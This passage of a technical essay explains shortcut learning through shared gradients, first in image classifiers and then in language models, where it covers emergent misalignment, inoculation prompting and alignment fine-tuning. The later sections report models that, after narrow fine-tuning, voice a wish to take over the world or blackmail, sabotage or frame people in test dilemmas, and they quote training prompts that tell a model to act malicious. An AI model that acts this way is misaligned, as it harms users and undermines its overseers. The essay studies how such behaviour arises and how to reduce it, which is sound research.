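The linear model in the worked example prefers the shortcut because of its size, but the linear models of Hermann and colleagues show no such bias because their data contain no private features. A linear model that cannot memorise ends at the same classifier however large the features are, so size affects only how long training takes. The nonlinear networks in the same study were biased even without anything to memorise, so memorisation cannot be the only reason networks use shortcuts.

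Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide two-layer networks, using a simplified formula for the similarity between examples. Let a be a feature's size and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, so that a larger μ makes it more predictive. A ReLU network is then more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

a² × μ²

Here too, size and reliability can compensate for each other. By this rule, a feature that is right 85% of the time beats one that is right 90% of the time if it is about 1.24 times as large. But the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative, so we can learn the direction of the bias from this analysis but little about how strong it is.

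In images, a feature's size can be the number of pixels it covers. A ResNet-18 relied more on a circle's colour than on a square's when the circle was four times as large, even if the circle's colour predicted the label less reliably. This may be why backgrounds are such common shortcuts. On the Waterbirds dataset, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each made networks more accurate on birds in the wrong surroundings.

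*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) connects availability with the largest eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, which correspond to the patterns a network learns fastest. In its experiments, a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the label increased, so the two properties are not independent once training has begun. When several shortcuts affected the same label, the availability measure did not detect the ones the network learned later. Waterbirds, for example, contains many more landbirds than waterbirds, and this imbalance acted as a second shortcut.

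### Averaged features and small changes to the input

Sharing can make a network fragile even when every feature reliably indicates the label. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies data that form k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres are orthogonal and have length √d, and each of the two labels covers about half the clusters, as "animal" might cover cats, dogs and horses. A two-layer ReLU network could use a separate neuron for each cluster, but the paper proves that gradient descent from small weights turns every neuron for a label towards the average of all that label's clusters.

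The averaged network classifies almost every new example correctly, but small, carefully chosen changes to the input can fool it. An example from one cluster activates the neuron only through that cluster's centre, so the output is about d. An attacker can subtract a little of every centre with the right label and add a little of every centre with the wrong one. Their effects on the output add up, so a total change of length √(d/k) is enough to flip the answer. A network with a neuron for each cluster could withstand changes proportional to √d, which is larger by a factor of √k, up to constants.

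With ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the cluster centres are about 78 apart, but changing an input by a distance of 17.5 flips the averaged network's answer. The proof requires far more dimensions, at least of the order of k¹⁰ for k clusters, although simulations with these numbers also produced averaged neurons.

More detailed labels prevent the averaging. Li and colleagues proved that a network trained to identify each example's cluster learns a separate direction for each cluster and reaches the best possible robustness, up to constants. They then merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and trained one ResNet-18 on the two groups and another on the ten original classes. The second network withstood attacks better when both were tested on telling the two groups apart, and the same was true on MNIST. With the detailed labels, examples from different clusters no longer pushed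 the same output in the same direction, so training no longer favoured treating different classes alike.

Reducing starvation also seems to help against such attacks. Pezeshki and colleagues report that their output penalty raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 30.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy on unchanged images stayed at about 93%.

### Learned but underused

In the worked example, the model has learned something about the core feature. If we set the shortcut weight to zero, the model outputs 0.27 for every new example and classifies them all correctly. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed that much the same is often true of real networks.

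In one experiment, a ResNet-50 was trained on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 95% of the images. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% when their backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. The same change raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94% for a network trained only on images with matching backgrounds. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%.

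The method they propose trains a network as usual, discards its last layer, and trains a new last layer on a small set of examples in which all the groups are equally common. The rest of the network does not change, so the method can only give existing features different weights.

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
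| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

In MultiNLI, a model must judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is to treat words such as "never" as signs of contradiction. Average accuracy falls when the model relies less on this shortcut, because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut is usually right.

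Izmailov and colleagues used the same method to examine group DRO, a training procedure that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.6%, compared with 68.8% for ordinary training. After retraining the last layer, the accuracy was 90% for group DRO and 91.1% for ordinary training. Group DRO had therefore improved how the network weighted its features, but not the features themselves. On all six of their datasets, special training improved the retrained result by at most one or two percentage points.

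*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports that, in smaller networks, separate groups of neurons handled the shortcut and the core feature. Retraining greatly reduced the last-layer weights on the shortcut's neurons relative to the others. Without retraining, those weights still declined if the shortcut was weakly correlated with the label, but the network kept the shortcut if the correlation was strong.

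Sometimes the core feature can't be recovered because the network hasn't learned it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks without pretraining on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture, the core feature, in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the images, training a new last layer could recover the core feature almost completely. When the digit always matched the label and the harder pictures were cars and trucks, recovery failed. Starvation can therefore prevent a network from learning a feature, but even a few exceptions to the shortcut usually leave enough gradient for the network to learn it.

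Another limit is that ordinary training learns the core feature well only if that feature is much less noisy than the shortcut, according to *Freeze then Train* (2022). Otherwise, the paper found, training made the features worse than they were in the pretrained network. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data. They concluded that it can help the worst-performing group but that the retrained network remains susceptible to shortcuts.

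Retraining the last layer also cannot make a network equivalent to one trained on different data. Image networks tend to classify objects by texture instead of shape. When texture and shape pointed to different classes, an ordinary ResNet-50 followed shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images without reliable textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

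### Pretraining and newer models

The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so they may have learned the core feature before they encountered the shortcut. Pretraining is the closest thing to a general solution so far. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining and network design affected feature quality far more than training methods designed to avoid shortcuts did. ConvNeXt, a large pretrained network, reached worst-group accuracy of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA with a new last layer.

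This nearly solves Waterbirds, but it needed balanced data as well as pretraining, and someone had to know what the shortcut was. On satellite images, which look very different from ordinary photographs, the same approach reached only 50% accuracy in the region where it did worst. Networks pretrained on ImageNet also still relied on the background, and Hermann and colleagues could change how much by altering its size or colour.

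Networks trained in the ordinary way still learn shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that networks relied almost entirely on simple shortcuts, such as the brightness of a background or the opacity of a watermark, and did very badly on minority groups. Choosing the network with the best validation accuracy didn't help, because the shortcut worked in the validation data too. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes reliance on shortcuts as common across machine-learning benchmarks.

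Models that combine images and text have far more pretraining than a ResNet, but they also use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two of them, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on examples in which a familiar shortcut gives the wrong answer. The more kinds of shortcut the training set covered, the better both models did on kinds it left out. But their accuracy on ordinary images fell, possibly because the models had learned new shortcuts from the fine-tuning examples.

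## What does the preference mean for language models?

Language models learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Engineers usually use the Adam optimizer for both stages. Adam weakens the advantage of common patterns but does not remove it.

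### Copies and wordings

Suppose several sentences in the pretraining text state the same fact, such as where someone was born, but each words it differently. In the toy model, the fact supplies 10/11 of the fit, or about 91%, when there are ten different wordings. If the text instead contains ten copies of one sentence, the fact and the wording each supply half, because they always occur together and get the same update at every step. Extra copies speed up learning without changing this split.

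The wording is probably the larger feature, because it involves every word in the sentence. If its squared size is ten times that of the fact, the fact supplies 9% of the fit when the model trains on copies of one sentence, however many there are, and 50% when it trains on ten different wordings. A model trained on identical copies could therefore recite the sentence perfectly and still fail to answer a question about it. We can't use this calculation to work out how many wordings a real model needs, because that depends on how strongly the model already responds to the fact.

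Different wordings push a real model in similar directions, at least in fine-tuning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compared the gradients that a one-billion-parameter Llama model got from different prompt templates and found an average cosine similarity of 0.54. These gradients were for whole templates, so those for single sentences would probably be less similar.

### When a model runs out of room

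If a model correctly completes "2¹⁰⁰ =", it may have memorised the answer or worked it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by comparing the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. The number of bits memorised about a text x is

log₂ max(p(x), p_ref(x)) − log₂ p_ref(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the trained model gives the text and p_ref(x) is the probability from the reference model. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻¹⁵⁰, the trained model has memorised 50 bits.

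Morris and colleagues measured how much small GPT-style models could memorise by training them on random sequences, which have no shared patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits of information. As the dataset grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters could store about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

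The figure varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to transformers that learned random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on deduplicated web text. With small datasets, the models memorised the passages and predicted new text badly. Performance on new text was worst when the information in the dataset was close to the model's capacity. Once the dataset exceeded that capacity, at around 100,000 passages, performance improved quickly and the amount memorised began to fall. Morris and colleagues call this grokking, although they compared models trained on different amounts of data rather than following one model over time.

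One proposed explanation is that a model without enough room to store every passage has to share information between passages. This cannot be the only reason models learn shared patterns, because the image networks in the random-label experiment had enough room to store their training examples. The length of training may explain part of the difference. If the text experiments used the same settings as those on random sequences, a model would have processed each of 100,000 passages about 20,000 times, leaving plenty of time to memorise whatever it did not learn from shared patterns.

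Large language models are trained on far more text than they can memorise. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about seven terabytes, or nearly 2,000 times as much.

They also tested whether their models could reproduce the rest of a passage exactly from its first 32 tokens. With very small training sets, the models could do this for every training passage. With large training sets, the models succeeded no more often on training passages than on new ones, so the remaining successes came from general knowledge of language. But real pretraining collections contain many repeated passages, which models can still memorise.

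### A narrow habit that spreads

Before fine-tuning, a language model already has many general patterns that the new examples could strengthen. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including claims that it wanted to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It did not occur when the code in the training examples was secure, or when the users in those examples asked for insecure code for teaching.

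Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the headline rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with 240 unfinished sentences, comparing models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became more misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run.

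Insecure code is a fairly weak trigger, and the results also depend on other details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, largely because they differed in length. "Misalignment" may also be too broad a label for what spreads. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

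### Why the general solution is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but it learns something broader. To find out why, Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models to learn only the narrow behaviour and compared this solution with the broader one (*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, 2025).

A model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects did not separate the two behaviours. When a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, the model still became generally misaligned. General misalignment disappeared only when there were 12 good examples for each bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

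Penalising any change in the model's answers outside medicine worked. The penalty used KL divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's predicted probabilities had moved from the original model's. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model can therefore represent the narrow solution, but ordinary training does not find it.

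Turner and colleagues compared the solutions in three versions of the experiment. One trained a single vector added to the model's internal signals. The other two used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small matrix of changes to them. The matrix had rank 1 in one version and rank 32 in the other.

| Test | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Scaled each trained change up and down to find the size with the lowest training loss | The narrow solution usually needed a larger change |
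| Loss | Compared the training losses at the best size for each | The general solution had the lower loss |
| Stability | Mixed in random changes orthogonal to the trained one | The narrow solution's loss rose faster |
| Continued training | Removed the penalty and went on training from the narrow solution | The model became generally misaligned |

The loss result is surprising because all the training examples were medical, so the narrow solution could in principle fit them. In the comments on the post, a team member suggests that the narrow solution has to recognise medical questions and sometimes fails to. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9, while the narrow model does so on 95% of the examples and gives it a probability of 0.01 on the rest. Their average losses are then about 0.11 and 0.33. A few missed cases can triple the loss because cross-entropy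 heavily penalises confident mistakes. The team had not yet tested this explanation.

The toy model can account for the norm result. Suppose one weight controls a general tendency towards bad answers and another controls bad answers about medicine. Every training example pushes both weights the same way, so the number of examples cannot explain why the general weight contributes more to the fit. But the weights can differ in how strongly they affect the output. If changing the general weight affects the output twice as much as changing the medical weight by the same amount, gradient descent from zero gets 80% of the fit from the general weight. Fitting the data with the medical weight alone would take twice as large a change as with the general weight alone.

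There is some evidence that the general direction has an unusually large effect. The general solution moved the model's predictions about twice as far from the original as the narrow one did, even on medical questions. It is still unclear why pretraining would create such a direction. Perhaps fictional villains and malicious people in the training text tend to behave badly in many ways, so a single pattern helps to predict all of this behaviour.

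Training without the penalty sometimes produced a narrow solution when it used very few different examples, repeated many times. The limit was about four examples with the rank-1 matrix and between 15 and 25 with the rank-32 one. We would expect this if the models were memorising the examples, since the larger matrix can store more. But these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some answered in Mandarin.

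*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for other ways to reach a narrow solution. No strong run both matched the training loss of ordinary fine-tuning and had better general alignment.

### Do the gradients agree?

Turner and colleagues measured the solutions that training reached, but not the gradients during training. If shared gradients cause emergent misalignment, then even early in fine-tuning, a training step on insecure code should also make harmful answers to unrelated questions more likely.

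Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared gradients for insecure code with those for the same code when the user had requested it for teaching. In one set of weights in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, gradients from the same dataset often pointed in similar directions, while those from different datasets were often orthogonal or opposed. The request evidently changes what the model learns from identical code. However, Giordani subtracted the average gradient before making the comparison, which exaggerates the opposition. If the two groups have average gradients of a + b and a − b, subtracting the overall average leaves b and −b, however large their common part a is.

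*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. It compares the gradients of harmful answers that fine-tuned models gave to questions unrelated to code with the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure coding examples. The table shows how often a random insecure example was more similar to the harmful answers than a random secure one was, where chance is 50%.

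| Model | Before fine-tuning on insecure code | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 43.1% | 86.5% |

The agreement is clear in the fine-tuned Mistral model but almost absent at the start of fine-tuning, when the explanation most depends on it. The agreement could therefore be a result of emergent misalignment rather than its cause. But the test may have missed some early agreement, because it used compressed gradients from only the last four blocks of each network, while Turner and colleagues found that the general direction had its strongest effects in the middle layers.

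Reddy and colleagues got better evidence from a different experiment. They used a small Qwen model to score the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by how closely each example's gradient matched the gradients of unsafe answers. Then they removed the top 20% and fine-tuned three other models on the rest. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, succeeded less often against all three. For a Qwen model, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 47.7% to 37%, whereas removing the 20% that another language model rated least safe only lowered it to 47.3%. Examples that look harmless can therefore make a model more likely to give unsafe answers. But when they removed 40% of the data, the attack succeeded about as often against a Llama model as when they removed none.

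The timing of emergent misalignment also counts against the simplest version of the explanation. If the general direction has the larger effect, the model should learn it first. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every five steps and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the insecure-code task before it became measurably more misaligned than the one trained on secure code. In five of seven affected runs, they could stop training early and keep at least 90% of the task performance without measurable misalignment.

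The general direction may have been growing before its effects were visible. Turner and colleagues found that some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers until the trained change was scaled up. Nobody has reported running that test on the early checkpoints from the insecure-code runs.

### Inoculation prompting

If a model learns a trait because it predicts the training examples poorly, making the examples easier to predict should reduce how much of the trait it learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this by adding an instruction to show the unwanted trait to each training example. They left the instruction out when they tested the model.

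In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish without capitals. The same method reduced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code also gives harmful answers to other questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples made those answers much less common, but the model still learned to write insecure code. An instruction that described the flaws in the code also reduced harmful answers, but a similar one that didn't mention the flaws did not.

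The shared-gradient explanation predicts much of this. Suppose the instruction by itself adds an amount b to the toy model's output on every training example. The initial error is then 1 − b instead of 1, and every weight ends at 1 − b times its usual value. With four examples and b = 0.9, the shared weight ends at 0.08 instead of 0.8, so the model shows little of the trait without the instruction. Language and capitals are separate parts of the output with separate errors, so an instruction can remove the gradient towards one without removing the gradient towards the other.

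The toy model also predicts that if an instruction is too strong, training on examples of a trait makes the model less likely to show it. If b is 1.2, for example, the shared weight ends at −0.16. *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025), a second paper with the same main title, reports a case of this in experiments with traits such as playfulness and brevity. An instruction's effect on the untrained model predicted its effect on training. When an instruction produced more of a trait than the training target did, the model ended up with less of the trait than it had before training.

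In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers and measured how strongly the gradient pointed along an "evil" direction in the model's internal signals. They had found this direction by comparing the signals for malicious and ordinary answers.

| Instruction during training | Loss on the malicious answers | Gradient along the "evil" direction |
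|---|---|---|
| None | 3.703 | 0.0122 |
| Neutral | 3.831 | 0.0145 |
| Asks for malice | 3.358 | 0.0023 |

Both measurements match the prediction, but a further test does not. If inoculation worked by removing the push along this direction, deleting that part of the gradient should also protect the model. Deleting it barely helped, leaving malice at 89.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. Reversing the push did work, reducing malice to 0.5. The direction can therefore affect what the model learns, but the model can learn malice without any push along it. Other directions may also carry the trait, and inoculation might weaken all of them.

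The model might instead learn to be malicious only when it gets the instruction. In the toy model, an instruction that appears in every training example is itself a shared feature. If it is as large as the trait's feature, each supplies half of the fit, so removing the instruction removes half of the fit. If three instructions were used in rotation, each would appear in a third of the examples, and the trait's share would rise to three quarters.

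Grant and colleagues found that rotating instructions worked less well than a single one. After training on flattering answers, sycophancy was 94.1 without inoculation, 41.1 with three rotating instructions and 5.6 on average with a single instruction. But a constant instruction is not enough by itself, since models trained with neutral or random sentences kept at least 95% of their malice. The two mechanisms probably operate together, with the instruction needing both to evoke the trait and to be a consistent cue for it.

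An inoculated model can still show the trait in the wrong setting. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code" could bring back general misalignment in models trained with a different instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to bring back a trait if it put the model in an internal state similar to the one the training instruction had produced, and that similarity in wording was a worse predictor.

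### Alignment training that stays narrow

Good behaviour sometimes spreads less easily than bad behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They fine-tuned it on several kinds of examples, none of which showed it misbehaving.

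| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best in those audits, even though in its training examples the user faced the dilemma and the model only advised. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate in the test dilemmas was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

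Shared gradients may explain these differences, although Kutasov and colleagues did not measure gradients. The examples of good actions were answers that a model had already produced without special instructions, so Claude probably gave them a high probability already, and they would have changed few of its weights. The researchers got the answers with ethical reasoning by instructing the model to think carefully about ethics, then removed the instruction before training. This is the reverse of inoculation, and it should lower the probability that Claude gives those answers. Ethical reasoning also applies to many more situations than refusing to sabotage a rival system does.

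One of their side results fits this explanation well. Training on well-behaved answers reduced misbehaviour more when they put an instruction to be ruthless in front of the answers. In the toy model, such an instruction makes b negative, which increases the error and therefore the amount learned.

Models can also extend good behaviour to situations where it is wrong. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that were all appropriate in their own context, then tested them in a related context where the same behaviour was harmful. For gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. As with the medical advice, the training data contained no examples that contradicted the broader rule.

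How far a behaviour spreads also depends on what the model learned beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models were supposed to have, then fine-tuned them on examples of behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed, so the documents must have changed which general patterns the examples strengthened.

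Documents have had lasting effects in some experiments but not in others. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, and the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse only in situations similar to those in the documents, and the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests of conversation and independent work, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour.
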